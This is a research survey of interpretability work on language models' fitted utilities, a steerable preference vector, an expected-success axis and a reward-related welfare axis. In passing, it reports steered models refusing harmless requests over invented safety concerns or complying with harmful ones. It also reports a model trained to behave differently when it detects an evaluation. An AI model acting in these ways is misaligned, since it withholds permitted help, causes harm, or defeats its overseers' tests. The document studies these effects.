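The meaning of a model's utilities depends on the task used to measure them. A model might correctly predict that most people enjoy a short story more than a tax form, answer that it would prefer a world with more short stories, and still pick the tax form when a user offers it both as tasks. So it helps to distinguish what is good for people, what a model ranks higher when asked, and what it chooses when the choice decides what it does next.

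### What people find pleasant

Early work dealt only with what is good for people. The ETHICS dataset contains thousands of pairs of short scenarios, and people judged which scenario in each pair a typical American would find more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, ran PCA on *embeddings* of these scenarios. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text. PCA worked best on the differences within pairs, because subtracting one scenario's embedding from the other's cancels what they share, such as being about toothbrushes. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the first component was higher for the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs. They used labels only to decide which end of the component was pleasant. BERT-large,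 an older language model trained on all the labelled examples, reached 74.6%.

The 73.7% is the best result from 14 models and several prompt wordings, so it is somewhat inflated. It still suggests that a model can learn a direction for human well-being from text alone. But "soft" and "hurt" differ in connotation, so the direction may be close to the evaluative factor in word meaning. An embedding model also doesn't make choices, so the result is not evidence about what a model prefers.

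### Fitting utilities to choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case position affected the answer, and chose informative pairs instead of covering all 124,750.

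To turn the answers into utilities, they used a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μx and a variance σx². The variance allows for answers that change from one query to the next. The predicted chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a language model picks a parrot over a mug 84% of the time, and a mug over a parking fine 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root is 1, and since Φ(1) is 0.84, each gap in utility must also be 1. Utilities of 2 for the parrot, 1 for the mug and 0 for the fine would fit. With these utilities, the model should pick the parrot over the fine Φ(2), or 98%, of the time. If it usually picked the fine instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no three utilities could match all three preferences.

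Utilities of 12, 11 and 10 would fit just as well, because the fit depends only on the differences between utilities. Utilities therefore show which outcome ranks higher, but not whether either is good.

Cycles were rarer in larger models. In the largest, they made up less than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to satisfying the *expected utility property*, under which the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, an even chance of the parrot or the fine should have a utility of 1, the same as the mug.

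The gambles are better evidence of values than the lack of cycles. A model that always picked the shorter description would also have no cycles, but that preference would not make the utility of a gamble match the average utility of its possible outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility and variance from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Utility can therefore be read from these models' activations, though a probe could get some of its accuracy from how pleasant an outcome's description sounds. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because the models learned from overlapping text.

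### Asking about experiences

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, applies the same method to conversations. According to Williams, the researchers put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which one made it "more happy / less sad". They call the fitted score *experienced utility* but take no position on whether the models are conscious.

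In twelve openly available models, probes trained on the last token's activation to predict this score got 82.9% of the choices right, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. Guessing would get 50% right, so the probes' improvement over guessing was about 95% of the fitted utilities' improvement. Nearly everything the utilities capture about these choices can therefore be read from one activation.

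It is less clear what that score measures, because the model could answer by judging how pleasant each transcript sounds. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website lists average scores for different kinds of interaction, adjusted so that zero separates good experiences from bad ones:

| Interaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Writing good news | +1.09 |
| Providing therapy | +0.75 |
| Formatting data | +0.50 |
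| Writing bad news | −0.12 |
| Producing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak (tricking the model into breaking its rules) | −1.63 |

Sentiment could explain the gap between good and bad news, but it doesn't easily explain why low-quality search-engine text scores far below data formatting, since neither needs to contain unpleasant words. It also doesn't easily explain why therapy scores well, since people in therapy often describe distress.

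Another experiment suggests a larger role for wording. The researchers optimized strings of text to win such comparisons. One string, optimized for a Qwen model, lists pleasant things including warm sunlight, children's laughter and just-baked bread. In contrived settings, models chose strings like this over saving a human life. That choice is easier to explain if the models were adding up the connotations of the words than if they were weighing consequences.

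These inputs also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and the sentiment of their replies, even though the team had trained the inputs only on choices. The team takes this as evidence that the measures have something in common. However, a list of pleasant phrases could make the next reply more cheerful without any shared measure of value. Outside this experiment, self-ratings and pairwise choices agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, and they agreed more in more capable models.

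### How coherent the utilities are

Later work on coherence has had mixed results. Ren and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of 56 models and again found a better fit in larger ones. But Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), as cited by Berg and Kaiser, found that models had some graded preferences about AI-specific outcomes, and that these were often not internally coherent.

A model may also answer one kind of question consistently but choose differently when the question is posed another way. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games. Hiding the social context or adding a learned vector to the models' activations moved their choices towards the largest payoff. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's pairwise answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny favouring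 any country when asked directly.

These results are compatible because a model can rank outcomes consistently under one wording and rank them differently under another. A probe trained on the first ranking may then be accurate on new outcomes but fail to predict the model's choices in a new setting.

Forced-choice answers only partly predict what a model does when it has more freedom. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model (2025)* compares models' verbal reports with their behaviour in a virtual environment. According to Berg and Kaiser, the topics models said they preferred often predicted their choices, even when those choices had a drawback.

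### A direction for preferred tasks

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, and each model had to pick one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that bring values into conflict. The researchers fitted a utility to each task using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues.

They then ran the model on each task alone and recorded its activation at the end of the prompt. They fitted a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict utility from this activation, and the probe's weights are the *preference vector*. They used another 1,000 tasks to tune the probe and the last 1,000 to test it. Because each activation comes from a single task, the probe cannot rely on a comparison the model has already made.

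The table shows how well its predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks.

| Model | New tasks | New tasks on a topic left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe on the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B did worse in both tests, and the gap was wider for unfamiliar topics. An earlier online report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives a correlation of 0.35 on unfamiliar topics for a smaller encoder, compared with 0.82 for the post-trained Gemma and 0.63 for the base model. Some information about preference is therefore present before post-training, even though a base model has no settled assistant character whose preferences it could reflect.

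Changing the preference while keeping the task the same is a more direct test, because a probe that detected only popular kinds of task could not track the change. When the researchers told the model that it adored or hated cheese, changes in the probe's scores for cheese tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. For tasks that mixed subjects, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, the correlation was 0.86. They also gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about one interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's score rose more for the task matching that interest than for any of the other 49 tasks.

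### Steering the choice

When Gilg and colleagues steered the two task descriptions in a pair in opposite directions, Gemma went from choosing the first task about 1% of the time to about 99%. They used 150 pairs, and the steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

The largest push was 6% of the length of a typical activation, compared with 50% for the emotion vectors that shifted Claude's preferences. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the preference vector seems to need a much smaller push. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, partly because larger pushes made the model's text less coherent, so the effects reported at the limits may be slightly inflated.

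The earlier report found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17%, even though it used only pairs where the model was already undecided. It used a vector from layer 31, whereas the later study found that steering works mainly in layers 17 to 26, which probably explains much of the difference.

In the earlier report, steering at the task's words also had no noticeable effect on how highly the model rated the task, though it changed which task the model chose. But steering at the start of the model's reply changed the ratings.

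The vector seems to change something partly like willingness or self-assurance, so "preference" may not be the best name for it. In open-ended conversation, subtracting the vector made Gemma refuse harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. Adding it made the model turn down some tasks as beneath it, and raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The direction doesn't come only from refusals on the harmful tasks, since refitting the probe without the collection of harmful requests gave a direction with a cosine of 0.96 with the original.

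### The evil persona

The preference vector's scores for harmful and harmless answers reversed order under the evil persona, which enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues tested 500 pairs of requests. They inserted prewritten answers into the conversation as if the model had given them, and measured the scores at the end of each answer.

The table gives the average score for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma.

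| Source of the score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The text encoder serves as a control because the evil persona's prompt is part of the conversation. A probe could in principle score a harmful answer higher by combining it with the words "cruelty" and "sabotage" in the prompt, without any information about what the model favours. The encoder processes the same conversation, and its probe was trained to predict the same utilities, so its scores should also have reversed if the words were enough.

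The encoder's probe can reverse in other cases. When a prompt instructed the model to lie, the probe's scores for true and false statements swapped. Its failure to reverse for the evil persona therefore supports the claim that the preference vector responds to something Gemma computes about the character's preferences. This result doesn't rule out every explanation based on the text, because Gemma may extract more from the conversation than the encoder does.

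The reversal is also fragile, occurring only in Gemma and only at the end of the prewritten answer. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not change sign at the end of the user's request in both models, and at the end of the answer in Qwen. Even in Gemma, the evil persona's preference for harmful answers was only about a quarter as large as the assistant's preference for harmless ones.

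Steering suggests that the vector does not track obedience to the persona's instructions. With the evil persona active, adding the vector to a harmless task made Gemma choose that task, even though the persona's instructions favoured harm.

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on the assistant predicts the choices of six other personas. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24, whereas the assistant's own utilities correlated with the evil persona's at −0.15. The probe therefore does more than predict the assistant's preferences and partly carries over, but 0.24 is a low correlation. For pairs of personas other than the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona the probe was trained on and at 0.43 with those of the persona it was tested on.

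The earlier report tested a character with the same name and nearly the same description, but used a different token, layer and set of tasks, and found a correlation of −0.16. So the evidence that the assistant and its opposite share a preference direction seems to depend on details of the measurement.

### Where the preference vector fails

The preference vector was easier to read in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering with it barely changed Qwen's choices. The largest difference in choice between the positive and negative settings was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as strongly raised the difference to at most 0.17. The test used only ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so it could have missed a method that works. Qwen is also a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its internal networks, and steering with a single direction tends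 to be weaker in such models. Still, a correlation of 0.94 between a direction and a model's preferences does not guarantee that the model uses the direction.

Probes can also fail to transfer between a model's default persona and one created by training. Qwen fine-tuned into a sadist chose the harmful task 78% of the time. The assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the assistant's, although each predicted its own persona's utilities well. Fine-tuning had apparently given the model a different preference structure.

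The Qwen result did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the original model's probe beat the simple baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters, including one trained to give subtly malicious advice. The models and training methods both differ, so it is unclear which difference explains the Qwen result.

Directions other than the preference vector also predict utility. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the first. On unfamiliar topics, performance collapsed after the first removal. The first direction therefore generalises across topics, while the later ones probably rely on facts about particular topics. But the second direction predicted preferences across personas nearly as well as the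 first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58, so even preference may need more than one axis.

Removing the vector while Gemma was choosing left its choice unchanged in 98 to 99% of pairs. By comparison, removing the sentiment direction from Pythia eliminated three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can choose without this one. They also consider whether removing any single direction is too small a change to affect choices. This second explanation fits poorly with their control, in which removing a random direction changed between 4 and 25% of choices.

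In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the entire activation at the end of the prompt with the one from a prompt listing the same two tasks in the opposite order. When they did this at every layer, Gemma's choice flipped in 57% of cases. Transfers between prompts with unrelated tasks still flipped about 31% of choices, so some of what they transferred was just a position, such as "the second option". By the end of the prompt, then, the activation holds a decision as well as information about how attractive each task is.

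### Choosing between described pain and pleasure

The preference vector comes from choices among tasks, but a general axis should also connect those choices to pleasant and unpleasant states. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) studies a game in which Gemma-2-9B picks a number from 1 to 3 and earns that many points. Some prompts say that picking 3 will cause it pain, and others say that picking 2 will give it pleasure. The model mostly avoided the painful option and often gave up a point for pleasure.

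A probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, even in the first layers. But the researchers fitted and scored it on the same prompts, so the result is not evidence that it generalises. They report an AUROC of 0.741 for a baseline that uses only word counts. Comparing the probe with this baseline does little to support the probe result, because the words "pain" and "pleasure" should be enough to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

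Steering along the pain–pleasure direction had a modest effect. Without steering, the model favoured 2 over 3 by a margin equivalent to about 78% to 22%. The largest push towards pleasure raised the 78% to about 90%, and the largest push towards pain lowered it to about 42%. Small pushes had almost no effect, and at one layer the effect reversed. Removing the direction lowered the 78% only to about 75%.

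Averaging over the pleasure and pain prompts may hide part of the effect. In the pleasure prompts, the described feeling comes with 2, so making it more pleasant should make 2 more attractive. In the pain prompts, it comes with 3, so the same change should make 2 less attractive. The experiment shows that pain and pleasure can be read from the prompts, but it is weak evidence that the model uses this direction to choose.

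### Injecting valence and observing a later choice

Berg and Kaiser's zone experiments are better evidence of a link between valence and choice. They built their valence direction by taking the average activation for passages about contentment, absorption in work, relief and serenity, and subtracting the average for passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. They then used it on two zones with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7".

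In the main test, the model wrote six short passages about each zone without steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again and added the direction only during the turns about one zone. They switched it off before asking which zone the model would continue in, so any effect on the choice had to come from information stored during the earlier turns.

In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. When the researchers asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed, as expected if the stored information concerns how good the zone is. Steering along directions for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow had smaller effects. Most of the models could still repeat the passages word for word when steered, so steering had not simply damaged their memory of the zone.

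Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, although the preference vector controlled its choices almost completely. The experiments differ in important ways, since Gilg and colleagues steered the descriptions of the options while the model was choosing, and Berg and Kaiser steered earlier text. But the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model's direction for pleasant states is interchangeable with its direction for preferred tasks.

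Berg and Kaiser conclude that the stored valence mainly becomes a property of the zone, more like "this is a good place" than "I felt good here". When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering those visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never visited either zone, would choose.

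The effect on choice emerged during direct preference optimisation, but the valence direction hardly changed between the base version of OLMo-2-32B and the later ones. Preference training seems to have connected choices to a direction the model had already learned from text.

The same model did not seek out the positive end of that direction. Berg and Kaiser let it experience an unexplained "adjustment" and then gave it a tool to apply the adjustment to itself. It used the tool in 13.5% of conversations when the adjustment was strongly positive, not reliably more than the 10% when there had been no steering. Yet it regularly used another tool to remove negative steering. If the direction were a single scale on which higher always meant more attractive, we would expect the model to seek positive steering as well as remove negative steering.

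## Expected success: whether the model's current attempt is going well

The preference vector predicts which task a model will choose before it starts. Once the model has started, a running estimate of whether its attempt is working could help it decide whether to continue or change course. Two research teams have found directions that seem to track how well an attempt is going, one using a guessing game and the other using models it trained in a maze.

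### The value function

Reinforcement learning has a standard definition of such an estimate. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *state* is the situation the learner is in. The *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a state if the learner keeps following its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. E is the average over everything that might happen from state s onwards.

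Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a puzzle and nothing otherwise. It has three steps left, and from here it succeeds 80% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of its state is 0.9² × 0.8, or about 0.65. With no discount (γ = 1), the value is 0.8, the same as the chance of success. If a wrong turn then cuts that chance to 30%, the undiscounted value falls to 0.3 before the model has received any reward.

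Expected success is different from liking an outcome. A model could be writing a very good redundancy letter even if it ranks that task near the bottom of its preferences, or it could be failing at its favourite kind of task.

The value function depends partly on how good the outcome is, because it includes the size of the reward. A 10% chance of 10 points has the same value as a guaranteed 1 point. Jiang and colleagues were looking only for the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. That likelihood matches the value function only if every success earns the same reward and rewards are not discounted.

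### Guessing a hidden rule

Jiang and colleagues built their value axis for the model Qwen3-8B from 300 conversations. In each one, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a rule it hasn't been told, such as "include a dash" or "mention a musical instrument". The user replies +1 or −1 to each attempt, and the player gets up to five attempts per paragraph. Between the second and sixth paragraphs, the player works out the rule, and from then on it gets every paragraph right on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns so that the researchers could control when the player discovered the rule, and Qwen only read the finished conversations.

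The researchers took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the point where it satisfies the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the words before the dash form one group and the words after it form the other. The axis at a given layer is

v = average over games of (mean activation after − mean activation before)

Both groups come from the same paragraph, so the effects of its topic and style largely cancel out. A new text's score is the average cosine similarity between its tokens and v.

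The AUROC above 0.95 comes from applying the axis to 25 new rules, using layers 21 and 22. The same method gave about 0.8 in a larger model, a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.3-Nemotron.

The axis is therefore not tied to particular rules, but the test on new rules still compares words before and after the dash. Words after the dash come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also do well. The player also states the rule just before it writes this paragraph, so its chance of success should already be high at the first word. The contrast may capture having met a requirement more than expecting to meet it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include quirks of how they built it, which makes the tests on other tasks more important.

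### Mathematics and code

The first of these tests used 455 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. After Qwen had solved a problem, the researchers asked whether its answer was correct and inserted "yes" or "no" as the reply. The reading along the axis was higher on "yes". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the reading was higher on "no", so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. Readings just before the reply also distinguished problems where Qwen mostly said its answer was correct from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

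The axis also tracked *backtracking*, in which a model interrupts its reasoning to correct itself. Of 4,550 solutions, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". Readings in these solutions were lower on average than in the others, even at the same distance into the text. The reading dropped sharply just before the phrase, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop.

Steering produced matching changes. The researchers gave Qwen 400 partly finished solutions and asked it whether each would reach the right answer. Qwen said "yes" more often when steered towards high value and less often when steered towards low value. High-value steering also made backtracking rarer, and low-value steering made it more common. On programming exercises, high-value steering led to shorter programs with fewer comments, while low-value steering led to long programs with rambling explanations.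 In the example Jiang and colleagues print, the high-value program uses the same algorithm as the unsteered one, so at least in that case steering changed only the presentation.

The results on damaged code fit the idea of expected success less well. The researchers took correct solutions to 225 programming exercises and damaged each in four ways: adding a logical bug, breaking the syntax, shuffling the lines, or replacing the variable names with single letters. The original code had the higher average reading in all four comparisons. But renaming variables doesn't change how well a program works, and the axis separated the original code from renamed code more clearly than from code with a bug. An axis for the chance of success should do the opposite. Perhaps Qwen estimates success but bases the estimate on how the code looks, or perhaps the axis partly tracks how normal a text looks.

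### Training a model to prefer a word

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether training could change what has a high value. They trained 50 copies of Qwen with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Each copy learned to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. Another ten learned to avoid a word.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
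|---|---|---|
| The model picks the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| The preferred word has the highest reading when it is the model's answer | 21% | 36.2% |
| The preferred word has the highest reading in the user's list (ten models) | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| The avoided word has the lowest reading when it is the model's answer | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The second row shows that the training affected the axis, since 21% is about chance and the share rose for 44 of the 50 words. But the models picked the preferred word far more often than that word had the highest reading. If the axis recorded which word a model prefers, the two figures should be much closer.

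The reading rises when the word is in the model's own answer and barely moves when it is in the user's list. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, rather than how desirable the word is. A steering test supports this conclusion. When they pushed an option in the user's text towards high value, the original model did not pick it more often. It picked the steered word about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often with a strong push in either direction. By contrast, steering with the preference vector on task descriptions controlled Gemma's choices almost completely.

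Jiang and colleagues also derived a second direction from the same games, the "boundary" axis. They subtracted the activations for the paragraph in which the player first satisfies the rule from those for the next paragraph, which follows the first +1. When they steered a word in the user's list along this axis, the model picked that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. They suggest that the boundary axis is closer to a general sense of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. The effect is modest and comes from ten words. Still, the same conversations produced one direction that influences choices and another that does not, so calling a direction a "value" axis does little to show whether it influences choices.

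When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the models to name variables using the word they had been trained to prefer, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they had under high-value steering. Other words made little difference. Models that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

### Which requests have a high value

On ordinary requests, the readings tracked how easy a task was more than how attractive it was. Jiang and colleagues scored about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, at the last token before the model replies. Prompts that asked the model to find a figure in a passage and give it in a fixed format had some of the highest readings. The question "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* had some of the lowest. A third of the prompts in the top quarter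 asked the model to extract information from a text, compared with none in the bottom quarter.

An axis for expected success should show roughly this pattern, since copying a number out of a report is dull but hard to get wrong. The researchers did not find the pattern when they scored the same prompts in the base model, and they conclude that post-training made Qwen more confident about precise requests and less confident about political ones. However, they used the axis from the post-trained model to score both models, and a base model has no assistant whose success it could estimate, so the comparison does not show when the axis itself arose.

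Jiang and colleagues also studied a version of the Nemotron model that other researchers had trained to recognise a fictional evaluation company and to write code differently when that company was testing it. Prompts that mentioned the company had higher readings than prompts that suggested real use, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7, compared with nearly zero before that training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate tests with reward, or that tests may have clearer criteria for success.

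### Rewards in an emoji maze

*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026), also published as *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, starts from rewards instead of a game that the model reads about. It studies what reward does to a model's activations when nothing else about the situation is good or bad. This matters because if developers reward polite answers, a direction that separates rewarded from unrewarded answers may only track politeness.

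The researchers built a maze from emoji of a card index, a triangular ruler and a receipt. At each turn, the model read its location and the emoji to the north, east, south and west, then replied with a single letter. The researchers called the reward tile Gold, the punishment tile Mold and the ordinary tile Path, but the model never saw these names. According to *functional wellbeing*, an unfinished replication, stepping on Gold earned 20 points, stepping on Mold lost 10, and each step on Path lost 0.1. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

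After training, Han and colleagues averaged the model's activations at moves that ended on Mold and subtracted the average for the other moves. They did the same for Gold. The resulting *Mold vector* and *Gold vector* pointed in nearly opposite directions.

Some of this opposition comes from the method, because each vector subtracts the moves that define the other. If the average activations for Gold, Mold and Path moves were equally long and perpendicular to one another, and the two subtracted groups counted equally, the Gold and Mold vectors would already have a cosine of −0.5. The researchers therefore also compared Gold and Mold each with Path alone. In the perpendicular example, that would give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors they found were still nearly opposite, so reward and punishment do seem to lie at two ends of one line in this model.

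The replication suggests that the opposition develops as a model learns the maze. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine in late layers was +0.15 early in training and −0.86 later. It was +0.09 in a Llama model that never mastered the maze. These results come from single runs in an unfinished project, so they are only tentative evidence.

### Checks on the maze vectors

Han and colleagues swapped which emoji brought reward and which brought punishment, then repeated the experiment, because the vectors might have been tracking something about the emoji themselves. A card index, for instance, might suggest tedious office work. After the swap, the effects followed the reward rather than the emoji. They also held across model families and sizes, different reinforcement learning algorithms, and training that adjusted either all of a model's parameters or only a small add-on.

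The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example moves. This training uses no reward signal, so the effects may not depend on reward in the technical sense. It may be enough for the model to learn which tile to aim for and which to avoid.

The vectors were also somewhat related to emotion. Under the logit lens, the Mold vector favours tokens about failure and impossibility. Williams also compared the vectors with 171 emotion vectors, built in the same way as those for Claude, and reports that the Gold vector fell on the pleasant side of their main axis and the Mold vector on the unpleasant side. Vectors for the same tiles from the model before maze training did not show this pattern. However, the cosine between the maze axis and the emotion axis was only +0.12, which is more than chance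 would give in a space of this size but means that less than 2% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

### What steering with the maze vectors does

Han and colleagues added the vectors to models doing tasks unrelated to the maze, and measured four things:

| Test | Adding the Mold vector | Adding the Gold vector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's own state and about the maze emoji | More negative answers | More positive answers |
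| School mathematics problems | More backtracking | Less backtracking |
| "Is your proposed answer correct?" | Lower probability of "True" | Higher probability of "True" |
| Requests from users | More refusals | More compliance |

The backtracking could become extreme. Williams quotes a model that repeatedly announces a mistake, starts again and interrupts itself, with lines such as "Wait — no, that's not right."

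The range of effects is the best evidence that the direction is broad. A vector that came from single-letter moves among office supplies changed how a model described itself, solved arithmetic problems and responded to requests. Each effect was what we would expect if things were going badly or well for the model. But none of them is clearly the seeking or avoiding that Williams looks for as a sign of pleasure or displeasure.

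He also distinguishes success from valence using cases where the two don't match. People often become more anxious as they get closer to a goal, and a calm chess player can follow how the game is going without feeling much. An unexpected pleasant smell is enjoyable but isn't progress towards a goal. If the axis estimates how well the model is doing, that estimate could trigger something like pleasure or displeasure without being either.

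Jhaveri and colleagues object to the term "functional welfare" for a different reason. They argue that if failing at a task is enough for low functional welfare, the term is little help in predicting what a model will do next, since a failing model might cheat, give up or become cautious. They would reserve the term for welfare-like behaviour that varies with the model's estimate of how it is doing.

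### Looking back or looking ahead

A value function predicts future outcomes, but much of the evidence for the welfare axis concerns outcomes that are already known. The maze vectors were taken as the model chose a move onto Gold or Mold, with the adjacent tiles visible in its prompt. In one test on mathematics problems, the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and took the reading immediately afterwards. A direction that responds to good and bad news would pass this test without predicting anything. The readings that Jiang and colleagues took before Qwen judged its own answers are better evidence of the model making its own estimate.

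Williams asks what a model could do with such a signal. It might use a signal of failure to change its later behaviour, but nobody has shown that the welfare axis works this way. During reinforcement learning, the training program changes the model's parameters directly, so the model does not need to represent the reward to learn from it. The model might instead use the signal to choose its next action, but comparing the available actions would require a separate reading for each, which Han and colleagues did not find.

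The backtracking results suggest a simpler use. A model could compare continuing with trying something else, and switch when the reading falls below some threshold. Pushing either axis down produces more backtracking, which is consistent with this. The maze cannot test the idea, because each tile turns into Mold after the model visits it, so retracing a path never helps.

### Before the maze training

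Han and colleagues argue that the axis existed before the maze training. Their evidence is that the vectors also steer models without this training, and that the effects appear in models that have only been pre-trained. They conclude that maze training *recruits* the axis by moving the model's representation of maze outcomes onto this existing direction.

The steering results show that the later layers of an untrained model already respond to this direction. Berg and Kaiser's valence direction was also present before post-training. But we should expect most short training runs to reuse directions that the rest of the network already responds to, because that takes less change than building new ones. It is more surprising that training reused this particular direction, since the emoji were neutral and it could have reused one that concerned only office supplies or compass points.

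*Is Functional Welfare Speakable?* (2026), a follow-up by Abdullah and colleagues, examined whether models can put into words what the axis represents. Jhaveri and colleagues report that a small but reliable share of the axis lies in the part of the activations that a model can verbalise. This share existed before any reinforcement learning, and the maze training increased it, which supports the claim that training strengthens an existing axis instead of creating one.

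Abdullah and colleagues also found that steering along the axis made models deny having inner states less often. This is weak evidence about whether the models have such states. Developers often train models to deny having them, and steering along this axis also changes how often a model refuses requests, so it could weaken both trained responses in the same way.

### Do both axes just track confidence?

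Confidence could explain many of these results. A confident model says that its answer is correct, rarely backtracks and leaves out explanations. Jiang and colleagues accept much of this, and describe their axis as tracking and changing confidence. When the goal is to answer a question correctly, expected success is the same thing as confidence in the answer, so this explanation is hardly an objection to their account.

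Expected success differs from confidence if "confidence" means only how certain the model sounds or how easily it can predict the next word. For example, a model could write "this approach cannot work" about its own proof with high certainty and low expected success.

Predictability would explain several of the odder findings about the value axis. Shuffled lines and single-letter variable names are unusual in published code. Preference training makes the preferred word more likely, and a request for output in a fixed format makes the start of the reply easy to predict. Jiang and colleagues also found that training Qwen on the answers to one benchmark raised readings for new answers from that benchmark, but not from a different mathematics benchmark. They attribute this to greater confidence in the domain, but the training also made that style of answer more familiar.

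The steering results are harder to explain by predictability. Making text seem more predictable should not make a model say "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct and "no" when asked whether it is incorrect. The value axis may therefore combine predictability with an estimate of success. Comparing texts that the model finds equally predictable would help separate the two.

The researchers tested whether the welfare axis tracks only the model's confidence. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the Gold reading was higher for correct answers and the Mold reading was higher for incorrect ones. The researchers then grouped answers by the model's confidence, for example putting together those it rated about 90% likely to be right. Within these groups, correct and incorrect answers still had different average readings. The averages should have been the same if the axis tracked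 only confidence, so the researchers conclude that it tracks something more.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the axis just copies the model's stated confidence. But the stated figure could still be a rough report of a more accurate internal estimate. The model could rate two answers at 90% while its activations contain evidence that one is more likely to be correct, and the axis could pick up that difference while still tracking only confidence. Also, when the reading comes after "That's right" or "That's wrong", the model has information that its earlier confidence could not include.

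The effects on sentiment are better evidence against a pure confidence axis, because being unsure of an answer gives a model no obvious reason to talk about itself more gloomily. But people who write hesitantly are often also unhappy, so a direction learned from their text could combine hesitancy and unhappiness without measuring progress towards any goal.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking the model for a false answer. If a user requests a false answer to "What is the capital of France?" and the model writes "Lyon", the attempt has succeeded, though the model should give that answer a very low probability of being true. An axis for expected success should read high, and an axis for confidence in the answer's truth should read low. A similar test could keep the villain story the same and change only the ending that the user asked for.

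### Repeated failure without steering

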